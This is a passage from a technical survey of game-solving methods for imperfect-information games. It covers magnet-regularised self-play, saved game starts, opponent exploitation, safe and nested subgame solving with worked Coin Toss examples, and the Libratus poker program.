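To test this, they gave every decision in three small games an extra "forfeit" action that scores worse than any normal loss. No sensible player would use it, so the equilibrium stays the same. In ordinary biased rock-paper-scissors, their moving-magnet method and PPO with a uniform magnet did about equally well, but the moving-magnet method did better with the forfeit action added.

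A harder version makes the player walk across a grid to the square for the chosen move, and counts failure to arrive in time as a forfeit. Almost every random walk fails, so a strong pull towards uniform play pushes the player towards forfeiting. By the time the pull has faded enough for the player to reach the squares, it is too weak to make the player mix moves, and the policy settles near a single move. In the grid version of biased rock-paper-scissors, training with the moving magnet converged within 2 million steps, while training with a uniform magnet and a linearly fading pull made no progress for about 7 million.

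The averaged network was usually less exploitable than the latest one, so it is the better one to deploy. These results come from 24 seeds per method, with exploitability computed exactly, but the games are tiny.

*GARIP* tests nearly the same idea against R-NaD's snapshots. The two methods tied when each used its best settings. Either can fail if its reference lags too far behind, because the reference then pulls the policy back toward outdated play. A snapshot replaced every 200 updates is 100 updates old on average but 200 at worst, while a running average can stay about 100 behind throughout. At those settings in the Coin Game, a small grid game, the snapshot method became exploitable in 10 of 40 runs and the running average in none. Across all the settings tried, the failure rates were 32% for snapshots and 25% for the running average, a difference within the margin of error. The practical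 advice is to shorten the lag when training collapses, with either reference.

*GARIP* also looks for games where a moving reference does not help. The next table gives a fresh exploiter's win rate against each frozen policy.

| Game | Running average | Snapshot | Fixed magnet | Plain self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 43% | 44% | 76% | 79% |
| Othello | 55% | 67% | 92% | 94% |
| Animal Shogi | 43% | 52% | 87% | 25% |
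| Hex (11x11) | 92% | 89% | 96% | 93% |

In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit. It also beat the running-average policy 59% to 40% over 2,048 games. The exploiter's win rate against plain self-play had fallen steadily during training, from 52% to 35% to 28%, so there was no cycling for the magnet to correct, and it only hindered learning. In Hex, no method learned to play well enough for the choice of method to matter.

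The fixed magnet's poor results do not contradict Rudolph and colleagues, because *GARIP* compares methods without weakening the pull toward the magnet over training. Longer training might also have raised the exploiters' low win rates, since each exploiter, except in Hex, trained for 400 updates against a policy that had trained for 1,000.

### Starting games from saved positions

All these methods can miss positions that self-play rarely reaches. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* starts a share β of training games from positions saved from earlier games. Those earlier games need to reach useful positions, but they can be played poorly.

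The experiments used the same kind of grid game, with 1,000 saved games from a player that chose moves at random but always walked to the right square. In four-card Goofspiel with squares 20 steps away, ordinary self-play stayed at an exploitability of about 6, so it learned nothing useful, while self-play with saved starts kept improving.

In games with hidden information, though, saved starts can teach the wrong strategy. Suppose that in biased rock-paper-scissors, player 1 writes down a hidden move first. Every training game starts after player 1 has written its move, and the saved moves are split equally among rock, paper and scissors. Player 2's best response to that mix is to always play rock, so it learns to do that. In the real game, player 1 could then play paper and win every time.

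In a game designed to expose this problem, training only from saved positions left exploitability above 0.7. Starting half the games normally, and adding a flag to the network's input that marks the type of start, lowered exploitability while keeping the exploration benefit. With the flag, the network can use what it learns about moving around the grid in both types of game but keep a separate strategy for the real game. The flag is set to "normal start" at test time.

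KataGo's training on hand-written cyclic positions closely resembles this method. Go has no hidden information, so the training couldn't distort beliefs in this way, but like any set of saved starting positions, it covered only those that somebody had thought of.

### Winnings lost against weak opponents

One objection is that low exploitability is the wrong goal when most opponents are weak, because a purely defensive policy wins less than it could.

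*AlphaExploitem* argues for exploiting such players. Its network reads a record of all previous hands against the current opponent and adjusts its play. It trains against a league of its past versions and against hand-written weak players, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds. In Leduc poker, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand from the weak players it had trained against and 1.16 from a set of new ones. The same network won 0.54 and 0.52 when the record of earlier hands was hidden from it, so about half of its winnings came from adapting.

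*AlphaExploitem* reports that this did not reduce performance against an equilibrium policy, but that is a lenient test, since even always playing rock breaks even against the equilibrium policy in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The study lacks a test against a trained exploiter, particularly one that plays badly for a while to draw the program into a counter-strategy and then exploits that counter-strategy. Nearly all of the weak players in the study kept to one fixed style.

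A designer can limit the risk by mixing the exploiting policy with the equilibrium policy. In the biased game, if a player uses the equilibrium policy in 90% of rounds and plays paper in the other 10%, it wins an average of 0.1 per round against an opponent who always plays rock, instead of 0, but loses an average of 0.1 against a best response. In general, a mixture that uses the exploiting policy a tenth of the time and the equilibrium policy otherwise has at most a tenth of the exploiting policy's exploitability. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how sure the designer is about the opponent. Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complicated games, policies with even moderately low exploitability tend to win reliably, so there may be less to gain from mixing.

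### Matching the method to the game

The goal in every row of the table except the last is to lower exploitability. Several rows can apply to the same game, since saved starts and league opponents can each be used with policy gradients.

| Kind of game | Compute and tools | Method to try first | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small enough to store every information set | One machine, or a cluster for limit hold'em | CFR+ or discounted CFR | The average policy's exact exploitability stops falling |
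| Large, with hidden information or simultaneous moves | A fast simulator, and enough runs to tune the entropy bonus | PPO or MMD with a fading pull | The policy settles on one move, or different seeds beat each other badly |
| The same, but with many useless actions | One extra copy of the network | PPO with a running-average magnet | The policy keeps returning to old mistakes, which suggests that the magnet lags too far behind |
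| Important positions are hard to reach | Saved games, and a simulator that can start from them | Add saved starts, with half the games starting normally | Play is good from saved positions and poor from the real start |
| A few distinct styles of play, with best responses that are cheap to train | Many separate training runs | Anytime or Global PSRO | Each new best response still wins by a wide margin |
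| Very large, and exploiters keep finding weaknesses | Many agents training in parallel | A league with dedicated exploiters | An exploiter from outside the league wins easily |
| Perfect information, and plain self-play does not cycle | Whatever self-play already uses | Plain self-play without a magnet | Exploiters trained at intervals win as often as before |
| Opponents known to be weak and fixed in their habits | A record of each opponent's past games | An adaptive policy, mixed with a low-exploitability one | Winnings fall when an opponent changes style |

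## Improving a strategy during play with safe subgame solving

Even a well-trained policy plays some parts of a large game badly. A program can do better by recomputing its strategy during play, when only a small part of the game remains. Researchers call this subgame solving, and they call the strategy computed in advance the blueprint.

Chess programs do something similar when they search ahead from the current position. This is risky in games with hidden information, because a solver can solve a subgame perfectly and still make the overall strategy much more exploitable. Subgame solving is safe if it cannot make the overall strategy more exploitable than the blueprint.

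Poker blueprints usually group similar hands. After some bets and public cards, the rest of the game is small enough for a solver to treat every hand separately. The subgame has to include every state that either player might confuse with the current one, so it covers every hand each player could hold.

### Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm explain the difficulty with a small zero-sum game called Coin Toss. One player, the owner, tosses a fair coin and is the only one who sees how it lands. The owner then either sells the coin or plays. Selling is worth 0.5 to the owner if the coin landed heads and −0.5 if it landed tails. If the owner plays, the other player guesses how the coin landed. The owner loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. The guesser can also forfeit, but this is never a good idea because it gives the owner 1.

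The subgame starts when the owner chooses to play. Let h and t be the probabilities that the guesser says heads and tails. The owner wins 1 unless the guess is right, so playing is worth 1 − 2h on average with heads and 1 − 2t with tails. A best response takes the better option for each side of the coin:

owner's best average = ½ max(0.5, 1 − 2h) + ½ max(−0.5, 1 − 2t)

If the guesser always says heads, the owner sells when the coin shows heads and plays when it shows tails, for an average of (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. If the guesser always says tails, the owner plays with heads and sells with tails, for an average of (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. The guesser does best by saying heads a quarter of the time and tails the rest. Playing is then worth 0.5 with heads and −0.5 with tails, exactly the same as selling, and the owner averages 0. The guesser cannot push this any lower, because the owner can average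 0 by always selling. (Brown and Sandholm give these probabilities correctly when they introduce the game, but a later passage has them the wrong way round.)

Now suppose that selling is worth −0.5 with heads and 0.5 with tails. The guesser should then say heads three quarters of the time, even though the coin, the guesses and their payoffs are the same as before. Selling lies outside the subgame, so no solver could find the right answer from the subgame alone.

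In the original version the value of the game is 0, so the owner's best average is also the guesser's exploitability. When h is at least 1/4 and t is at most 3/4, the formula simplifies to

exploitability = 0.75 − t

Starting from Brown and Sandholm's blueprint, the methods below all produce strategies in this range, so guessing tails more often makes these strategies less exploitable.

### Unsafe solving

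Brown and Sandholm's example blueprint is deliberately poor. The guesser says heads half the time, says tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. The owner plays three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Against this guesser, playing is worth 0 to the owner with heads and 0.5 with tails. The owner's best response is to sell with heads and play with tails, so the blueprint's exploitability is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.50.

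The guesser's strategy becomes more exploitable if we try to improve it in the most obvious way, by assuming that the owner has followed the blueprint so far. Under this assumption, Bayes' rule implies that an owner who plays has heads with probability (3/4)/(3/4 + 1/2) = 0.6. The guesser's best reply is then to say heads every time, which is right 60% of the time if the assumption holds. But an owner who knows this will play only with tails, so exploitability rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

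This is unsafe subgame solving. It fails because the solver treats the opponent's earlier choices as fixed, although a real opponent can change them. *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) proves that unsafe solving can fail even when the blueprint is an exact equilibrium and the solver makes no errors. In rock-paper-scissors with a hidden first move, if player 1 chooses each move a third of the time, every reply by player 2 has an average payoff of 0. The solver may therefore return "always rock", which player 1 can beat by switching to paper.

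Ganzfried and Sandholm also give a condition under which unsafe solving works. Suppose every strategy with exploitability above ε in the full game also loses more than δ to a best response inside the subgame. Then a solution within δ of equilibrium in the subgame is within ε of equilibrium in the full game. The method therefore works if the opponent can punish bad play without changing anything earlier. Coin Toss is a bad case because the owner has no moves left after choosing to play. Late betting rounds in poker are more favourable because both players still have decisions to make. Re-solving the final round of no-limit hold'em in this way significantly improved their program's results against the strongest programs from the 2013 computer competition.

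### Resolve

The earliest safe method is Resolve, from Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*. It solves an augmented subgame, which is the subgame plus an extra decision for the opponent at the start. In Coin Toss it works like this:

1. Chance picks heads or tails. The probabilities depend on chance and the guesser's own earlier moves, but not on the owner's strategy, so here they are equal.
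2. The owner sees the coin and either enters the subgame or takes a fixed sum, the alternative payoff. This equals what a best response would earn against the blueprint in the subgame: 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails.
3. If the owner enters, the guesser guesses as usual.
4. The solver finds an equilibrium of this small game. The program keeps the guesser's strategy and discards the owner's.

The owner can always take the alternative payoff, so the owner gains by entering only if entering pays more. The guesser can prevent that gain by following the blueprint, so at equilibrium entering is worth no more than the alternative payoff with either side of the coin. Since the owner's options are no better than before and nothing outside the subgame has changed, the guesser's strategy cannot have become more exploitable.

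Limiting the owner to these payoffs requires 1 − 2h ≤ 0 and 1 − 2t ≤ 0.5, so h must be at least 1/2 and t at least 1/4. Any strategy that meets both conditions is a solution. The guesser can say tails anywhere from a quarter to half of the time, so exploitability can be anywhere from 0.50 down to 0.25. The blueprint is one of these solutions, even though it includes pointless forfeits.

Burch and colleagues originally wanted to save memory, so returning the blueprint was acceptable. A complete strategy for limit hold'em would take more than 200 terabytes. With Resolve, a program can discard its strategy for a subgame, keep only the opponent's values at the subgame's start, and rebuild an equally good strategy when play reaches it.

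A test of this in Leduc poker started from a nearly exact equilibrium and discarded everything after the first betting round. As the solver ran longer, the exploitability of the rebuilt strategy approached zero with Resolve but levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand with unsafe solving.

The next experiment started from a coarse blueprint that ignored some differences between public cards and had an exploitability of 0.382. Resolve reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29 after 2,000 solver iterations, while unsafe solving left it at 0.39. But in direct play against the original blueprint, unsafe solving did slightly better than Resolve, by about 0.004 chips per hand.

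### Maxmargin

Resolve stops once the owner gains nothing by entering the subgame. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, introduced a method, Maxmargin, that tries to make entering as unattractive as possible. They define a margin for each of the opponent's information sets at the start of the subgame:

margin = alternative payoff − what the opponent can earn by entering

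Resolve requires only that no margin be negative. Maxmargin makes the smallest margin as large as it can. In Coin Toss the margins are

- heads: 0 − (1 − 2h) = 2h − 1
- tails: 0.5 − (1 − 2t) = 2t − 0.5

Any probability of forfeiting leaves less for guessing heads or tails, so the solver sets it to zero and t = 1 − h. Raising h increases the heads margin and reduces the tails margin, so the smaller margin is largest when the two are equal. This happens at h = 5/8 and t = 3/8, where both margins are 1/4. Exploitability is 0.75 − 3/8 = 0.375.

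That improves on 0.50, and unlike Resolve's improvement, it does not depend on which solution the solver finds. But reducing the value of playing with heads from 0 to −1/4 has no benefit, because a sensible owner sells with heads anyway, for 0.5.

### Reach and gifts

Brown and Sandholm's Reach method accounts for what the opponent gave up to enter the subgame. Against the blueprint, an owner with heads earns 0.5 by selling and 0 by playing, so playing is a mistake that loses 0.5. They call this difference a gift. The guesser can let the value of playing with heads rise by up to 0.5 without making it better than selling, and can use that freedom to defend against tails.

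Reach adds the gift to the alternative payoff, which raises it from 0 to 0.5 for heads. For tails, the owner does better by playing than by selling, so there is no gift and the alternative payoff stays at 0.5. The margins are now 2h − 0.5 and 2t − 0.5. Reach-Maxmargin equalizes them at h = t = 1/2, which lowers exploitability to 0.25.

Brown and Sandholm's Theorem 1 says how much this must help. Take any information set at the start of the subgame that the opponent's best response to the new strategy reaches. Let M be its margin, including gifts, and let p be the probability that chance and the program's own moves lead there. Then

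new exploitability ≤ old exploitability − p × M

Here "old" means that the program re-solves all the other subgames but keeps the blueprint in this one. In Coin Toss, an opponent playing the best response enters only with tails, which comes up half the time. The bound is 0.50 − ½ × ¼ = 0.375 for plain Maxmargin and 0.50 − ½ × ½ = 0.25 for Reach-Maxmargin. Both match the exact values. The condition about the best response matters because a large margin guarantees no improvement if the opponent would avoid that part of the game anyway.

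A gift can be used only once. Suppose that after the owner chooses to play, a public random draw sends the players to one of two identical guessing rounds. Under the blueprint, the other player guesses heads and tails equally often in both rounds. Playing is then worth 0 to the owner whether the coin is heads or tails, so the gift with heads is again 0.5, and the blueprint's exploitability is 0.25.

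If the program re-solved only the first round, it could always say tails in that round. An owner who plays with heads would earn 1 in the first round and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.5. An owner who plays with tails would average −0.5. Both averages equal what the owner would get by selling, so exploitability would fall to 0.

But the program re-solves whichever round it reaches, which has the same effect as re-solving both. If it always says tails in both rounds, playing with heads is worth 1 and exploitability returns to 0.25. With three rounds and a blueprint in which the program says heads 3/8 of the time, the same mistake would double exploitability from 0.125 to 0.25.

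The program therefore has to split the gift among the subgames so that the increases in the opponent's value, each weighted by the probability of reaching that subgame, add up to no more than the original gift. With two rounds, the program can raise the alternative payoff for heads by 0.5 in each.

A gift can shrink if selling leads to more play instead of ending the game. The program would then re-solve that part too, which might reduce the value of selling with heads from 0.5 to 0.25 and halve the gift. Theorem 1 therefore uses a lower bound on each gift. In their experiments, Brown and Sandholm count only what the opponent could have earned by an action that ends the game at once, such as folding. A program that uses the blueprint's full gifts is still safe if it splits them correctly, but it loses the theorem's guarantee of a definite improvement.

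### Estimated payoffs

Reach-Maxmargin still leaves an exploitability of 0.25 because the alternative payoff for tails comes from the blueprint. The owner earns 0.5 by playing with tails only because the blueprint's defense is so poor, and the solver uses that value as its benchmark.

Suppose the solver knew that playing would be worth 0.5 with heads and −0.5 with tails if the guesser used the best possible strategy. With these as the alternative payoffs, the margins are 2h − 0.5 and 2t − 1.5. If the guesser never forfeits, the margins add up to 0, so the solver can do no better than to make both 0. That gives h = 1/4 and t = 3/4, the optimal strategy. Resolve finds the same solution, because every other strategy makes at least one margin negative.

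| Method | Alternative payoffs (heads, tails) | Probability of guessing heads | Probability of guessing tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | – | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | – | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Resolve | 0, 0.5 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Maxmargin | 0, 0.5 | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0.375 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 0.5, 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Maxmargin or Resolve with equilibrium values | 0.5, −0.5 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

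Nobody knows a game's equilibrium values without solving it, but a program may be able to estimate them well. Brown and Sandholm solved a poker game that ends after the second betting round, and found that player 2 wins about 37 mbb/h in perfect play. They also solved a simplified version 0.02% as large. Its strategy for player 2 could lose 21 mbb/h instead of winning 37, and its strategy for player 1 could lose 112 instead of 37. Yet player 2's expected winnings in the simplified game were 35 mbb/h, close to the true 37. They therefore estimate the alternative payoffs by calculating how much the opponent could earn against the blueprint while restricted to the simplified game.

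**Estimated payoffs give up the safety guarantee.** If the estimates are wrong, the new strategy can be more exploitable than the blueprint. Theorem 2 limits the damage for Maxmargin in games where players see each other's actions, as in poker. Let Δ be the largest error in any estimate. Then

exploitability ≤ lowest achievable exploitability + 2Δ

"Lowest achievable" means the best the program could do by changing its strategy only in the subgames. Suppose the estimates in Coin Toss are 0.6 and −0.6, so Δ is 0.1. Maxmargin then gives h = 0.2 and t = 0.8, and the owner does better by playing with heads, which earns 0.6, and selling with tails. Exploitability is (0.6 − 0.5)/2 = 0.05, well below the limit of 0.2. But if the blueprint had already been optimal, re-solving would have raised its exploitability from 0 to 0.05, which a safe method never does.

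Solvers can also overfit to the estimates. Suppose the opponent can enter a subgame with either of two hands, and the estimates are 1 for the first and 10 for the second. One strategy holds the opponent to 0.99 and 9.99. Another allows 1.01 with the first hand and 0 with the second. Resolve and Maxmargin choose the first strategy, because the second has a slightly negative margin for the first hand. If the estimates are at all uncertain, the second strategy is better.

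To fix this, Brown and Sandholm use distributional alternative payoffs, which replace each alternative payoff with a random draw from a distribution around the estimate. In the solver's model, the opponent sees the number drawn before deciding whether to enter, and the program does not. If both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the option to enter is worth about 0.39 with each hand under the first strategy, for a total of 0.79. Under the second strategy, it is worth about 0.40 with the first hand and almost nothing with the second, so the solver now chooses the second strategy. For each information set, Brown and Sandholm set the standard deviation to the gap between the blueprint's estimate and what a true best response would earn there.

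### Results in poker

Brown and Sandholm tested the methods on versions of no-limit hold'em small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Flop hold'em ends after the second betting round and turn hold'em after the third. In flop hold'em, each sequence of bets leads to 1,286,792 information sets, which the blueprints combined into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. In turn hold'em, each sequence leads to about 55 million, and the blueprints used 200, 2,000 or 20,000 groups. The program re-solved the last betting round without grouping. The table shows exploitability in mbb/h for four of the nine settings. "Large" flop hold'em allows more bet sizes than "small".

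| Method | Small flop, 200 groups | Small flop, 30,000 groups | Large flop, 30,000 groups | Turn, 20,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 88.69 | 9.13 | 41.41 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe solving | 14.68 | 0.55 | 396.8 | 79.34 |
| Resolve | 60.16 | 5.41 | 23.11 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 30.05 | 4.34 | 19.50 | 234.4 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 29.88 | 4.15 | 18.80 | 233.5 |
| Resolve with estimates | 11.66 | 2.42 | 30.09 | 76.44 |
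| The same, with distributions | 10.44 | 3.43 | 10.54 | 74.35 |
| The same, with distributions and gifts | 10.21 | 2.26 | 9.84 | 72.59 |

Unsafe solving beat all three safe methods in eight of the nine settings, often by a wide margin. In small flop hold'em with 30,000 groups, it had the lowest exploitability of any method. But in large flop hold'em with the same number of groups, it raised exploitability from the blueprint's 41.41 mbb/h to 396.8. This increase was not predictable from the blueprint. With 2,000 groups, unsafe solving had reduced the exploitability of a much worse blueprint from 165.2 to 38.22 mbb/h.

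In games where exact exploitability is infeasible to compute, a designer could not tell which of these outcomes to expect. This is the main argument for a safe method, even though it typically gives a worse result.

Estimated payoffs were a good compromise in these tests. They never left the strategy more exploitable than the blueprint, although nothing guaranteed this. In large flop hold'em with 30,000 groups, plain estimates did worse than Resolve and Maxmargin, and adding distributions cut exploitability from 30.09 to 10.54. Adding distributions increased exploitability in only one setting, small flop hold'em with 30,000 groups. The full combination in the last row beat unsafe solving in six of the nine settings.

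Gifts helped every time, but only a little. The program re-solves just after three public cards appear. Those cards have 1,755 distinct possibilities, so each subgame gets a tiny share of any gift. Many of these shares go to subgames where they don't help, even though larger shares would help elsewhere. Brown and Sandholm therefore tried scaling the gifts up by 1,755, which breaks the splitting rule. In turn hold'em with 20,000 groups, this reduced Reach-Maxmargin's exploitability from 233.5 to 175.5. But in one flop game, the best of the scales they tried was about 1,000, and scaling by 100,000 did worse than using no gifts.

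### Choosing among equally good solutions

Resolve has a range of 0.25 to 0.50 in Coin Toss because, under every solution to the augmented subgame, the owner gains nothing by entering. A strategy that forfeits a quarter of the time therefore has the same value there as one that never forfeits. In the real game the owner does enter, so the two strategies perform differently.

*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that augmented subgames typically have infinitely many equilibria, all with the same value in the solver's model but with very different exploitability in the full game. An ordinary solver returns whichever one it happens to reach.

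The solution is to assume that the opponent sometimes enters the subgame by mistake. At each extra decision in the augmented subgame, the opponent must choose every option with probability at least ε times a fixed weight called the prior. The solver looks for the equilibrium that remains as ε shrinks to zero. The program must then play sensibly even in places that a perfect opponent would not enter. The result is safe because it is still an equilibrium of the augmented subgame.

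The prior determines which mistakes the program prepares for. Kubíček and colleagues take it from the blueprint, so an opponent's hand gets more weight the more often it would reach the subgame under the blueprint. Their method uses the prior only to choose among solutions that are already safe, whereas in unsafe solving the same information can override everything else.

Coin Toss shows both the benefit and the limits of this idea. In the blueprint, the owner enters the subgame with heads and tails in the ratio 3 to 2. With that prior, the guesser never forfeits and says heads as often as Resolve's conditions allow, so h = 3/4 and t = 1/4. Exploitability is 0.50, no better than the blueprint. If the prior gave more weight to tails, the guesser would choose h = t = 1/2, and exploitability would be 0.25. The second prior is more realistic, because an owner playing a best response enters only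 with tails, but this blueprint gives more weight to heads.

Kubíček and colleagues tested 45 blueprints, 25 from different stages of counterfactual regret minimisation and 20 random, for each of three small games: five-card Goofspiel, Leduc poker and a version of Liar's Dice. Using the blueprint as a prior did not increase exploitability, and in some cases it cut it by more than half compared with an ordinary solver. Resolve gained more than Maxmargin. Unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints but worse as they improved. Resolve with the blueprint prior matched it without the risk. With the prior, the solver needs more iterations to converge fully, but stopping early was no worse than using no prior.

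The results also help explain why DeepStack's developers found that Resolve worked better than Maxmargin in early tests. Researchers had generally considered Maxmargin the better method because it has the stronger guarantee and every Maxmargin solution is also a Resolve solution. The usual explanation for the test results was that Maxmargin suffers more from inaccurate value estimates.

Kubíček and colleagues prove that Resolve's best solution can beat every Maxmargin solution even when all the values are exact. In Coin Toss, for example, Resolve can reach 0.25, while Maxmargin always gives 0.375. Maxmargin is designed to improve on the blueprint by the same amount everywhere, even where this is useless. Resolve leaves more freedom in choosing a solution, which helps if something like a good prior selects the right one.

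Resolve and Maxmargin can't always repair a bad blueprint. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors with a hidden first move, the second player's blueprint is to always play rock. The first player earns −1 with scissors, and the second player can keep that payoff from rising only by always playing rock. Both methods therefore return the blueprint, which has the worst possible exploitability.

Gifts can sometimes widen the choice of strategies. In Coin Toss, adding the gift of 0.5 to Resolve's alternative payoff for heads relaxes the first condition to h ≥ 1/4. Exploitability can then range from 0 to 0.50, and a prior weighted towards tails yields the optimal strategy. Kubíček and colleagues leave testing priors with gifts to future work.

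### When the solver is not exact

All the safety guarantees assume that the solver reaches an equilibrium of the augmented subgame. During play it has limited time, so it will usually stop a little short. Burch and colleagues calculated how much this can cost. Let n be the number of information sets through which the opponent can enter the subgame. Let ε₁ be the most by which any alternative payoff falls short of what a best response would earn there, and let ε₂ be the solver's remaining error. Then exploitability rises by at most

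(n − 1) × ε₁ + ε₂

The first term can be large in poker, where the opponent may hold any of about a thousand hands. If the alternative payoffs are exact, this term is zero and only the solver's error remains.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) carries out Resolve by continuing to train the policy network during play, using regularised Nash dynamics. A small temporary network controls when the opponent enters the subgame, another network generates the hidden states to train on, and a third estimates the alternative payoffs. This avoids listing every state in the subgame, but all three networks can introduce further errors.

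They re-solved every decision in three small games and computed the exact exploitability of the combined strategy. Resolve substantially improved weak blueprints. With the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc poker, it slightly increased exploitability, even with extra solving time. They suspect that the increase came from errors in early subgames carrying over into later ones, and from noise in the sampling and the networks.

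They also propose a different kind of protection, which is to pull the policy towards the blueprint throughout the solving, using the blueprint as a fixed magnet. If the blueprint has exploitability ε and the pull has strength η, they prove that solving the whole game in this way gives an exploitability of at most

ε + R × √(4ε/η)

where R measures the size of the payoffs. The better the blueprint, the less the solver can change it. The bound is loose, however. With R and η both equal to 1, a blueprint with an exploitability of 0.01 could end up at 0.21. And if the program solves only a subgame, assuming that the opponent followed the blueprint until then, the bound applies only inside that subgame.

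Tests on rock-paper-scissors and a biased version of matching pennies started from blueprints with an exploitability below 0.02. The strategy stayed close to equilibrium with the fixed magnet, but when the magnet moved along with the policy, as in ordinary training, the strategy drifted towards a best response to the blueprint and became highly exploitable. With Resolve, exploitability rose at first, while the temporary network learned when the opponent should enter, and then settled slightly above the blueprint's.

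## Nested subgame solving and later search methods

A poker blueprint usually covers only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot, the whole pot and all-in, but an opponent in no-limit hold'em can bet almost any whole number of chips. A bet of three quarters of the pot is then an off-tree action, a move missing from the blueprint's simplified game, so the program has to find a reply during play.

### Rounding the opponent's bet

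The traditional way to handle a bet outside the blueprint is action translation, which treats it as a similar bet in the blueprint and plays the blueprint's reply. According to Brown and Sandholm, all the leading programs in the annual poker competition used this method.

Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, explain how an opponent can profit against a program that treats bets of 0.5 and 1.5 times the pot as pot-sized bets. The opponent can bet large with good hands and small with bad ones, and the program will respond to both in the same way.

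Suppose the pot is 100 chips in the last betting round, and the opponent holds either a certain winner or a certain loser. The correct defence against a bet of 100 is to call half the time, which makes bluffs break even. If a program treats all three bets below as pot-sized, it calls each of them half the time. The table shows the opponent's average winnings.

| Bet | With the losing hand | With the winning hand |
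|---|---|---|
| 50 | ½(100) − ½(50) = 25 | ½(100) + ½(150) = 125 |
| 100 | ½(100) − ½(100) = 0 | ½(100) + ½(200) = 150 |
| 150 | ½(100) − ½(150) = −25 | ½(100) + ½(250) = 175 |

The opponent gains 25 more chips with each hand by betting 50 with the loser and 150 with the winner than by betting 100 with both. These bets would reveal the hand to a program that distinguished between bet sizes. The opponent only needs to know which bets the program treats alike, not its strategy. Schnizlein and colleagues developed a method that estimates this accurately within 100 hands.

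Randomising the translation makes it harder to exploit. The best version before nested solving was the pseudo-harmonic mapping, from Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*. For a bet of x times the pot that falls between known bets A and B, it chooses A with probability

(B − x)(1 + A) / [(B − A)(1 + x)]

and B otherwise. A bet of 0.75 times the pot becomes a half-pot bet with probability 3/7 and a pot-sized bet with probability 4/7. In the example above, the correct calling rate against a bet of x times the pot is 1/(1 + x), which is 2/3 for a half-pot bet and 1/2 for a pot-sized bet. The program therefore calls with probability 3/7 × 2/3 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 4/7, which is exactly right for a bet of 0.75.

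That works for the last bet of a hand. If more rounds remain, the program also has to play them with a strategy for the wrong pot size. After it calls a bet of 75 into a pot of 100, the real pot is 250, but its strategy is for a pot of 200 or 300.

### Nested solving

Brown and Sandholm's alternative is to solve a new subgame for the bet that the opponent actually made. Their "inexpensive" method has five steps:

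1. The opponent makes an off-tree bet.
2. The program builds a subgame that starts just after the bet and includes every hand the opponent could hold. Later bets in this subgame can again be limited to a few sizes.
3. For each of those hands, the program sets an alternative payoff. It uses an estimate of the most that the opponent could have earned from this point using only moves in the blueprint's simplified game.
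4. The program solves the subgame with a method such as Resolve or Maxmargin, and adds the solution to its blueprint.
5. If the opponent makes another off-tree bet later in the hand, the program repeats the process from the extended blueprint. This repetition is why the method is called nested.

The alternative payoffs in step 3 push the solver towards a reply that makes the unfamiliar bet no more profitable than the familiar ones. Brown and Sandholm found that the blueprint generally needs to include only a few near-optimal bets for these payoff estimates to be accurate.

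The method loses the safety guarantee, as methods that use estimated payoffs always do. A safe method requires the payoff the opponent could get against the blueprint's reply, and here the blueprint has no reply. The program could create one by translation and then improve it safely, but translation is so exploitable that the translated reply would be a poor starting point.

The "expensive" method starts the subgame just before the opponent's bet, adds the new bet to the options there, and recalculates the replies to all of them. Unsafe solving needs this method because it uses the probability that each hand would make the bet, which the blueprint doesn't have for an off-tree bet. If the off-tree bet is the first move of the game, the program has to solve the whole game again.

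Brown and Sandholm tested these methods on a version of flop hold'em with bets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times the pot. One player's blueprint lacked the 0.75 bet, and the opponent could make that bet at any time. They did not group hands, so the missing bet was the only simplification. The table gives the exploitability of the player without the bet.

| Method | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Translation with the pseudo-harmonic mapping | 1,465 |
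| Nested Resolve | 150.2 |
| Nested Reach-Maxmargin, expensive | 149.2 |
| Nested unsafe solving, expensive | 148.3 |
| Nested Maxmargin | 122.0 |
| Nested Reach-Maxmargin | 119.1 |

Every form of nested solving reduced exploitability by about 90% or more. The choice among them mattered much less, and the version of Reach-Maxmargin that needs more computation did worse than the one that needs less. Translation was strikingly exploitable even though only one bet size, halfway between two known ones, was missing. The experiment covers only one such gap in a game with two betting rounds, so the exact figures may not carry over to full hold'em.

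### Libratus

Brown and Sandholm used these techniques in Libratus, their program for two-player no-limit hold'em. Libratus followed a blueprint for the first two betting rounds. When play reached the third round, it solved the rest of the game without grouping similar hands, and it solved again after every later bet by the opponent.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading specialists over 20 days. The specialists split a $200,000 prize pool according to their results. Libratus won by 147 mbb/h, almost three times what a professional aims to win, with a statistical significance of 99.98%.

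The match was long enough for the players to look for weaknesses, but the evidence on exploitability comes only from the smaller poker games.

### Stopping before the end of the game

Libratus could solve to the end of a hand because only two betting rounds were left. A solver that starts earlier has to stop partway and estimate the value of what follows. Chess programs give each position a fixed value, but this can fail in games with hidden information.

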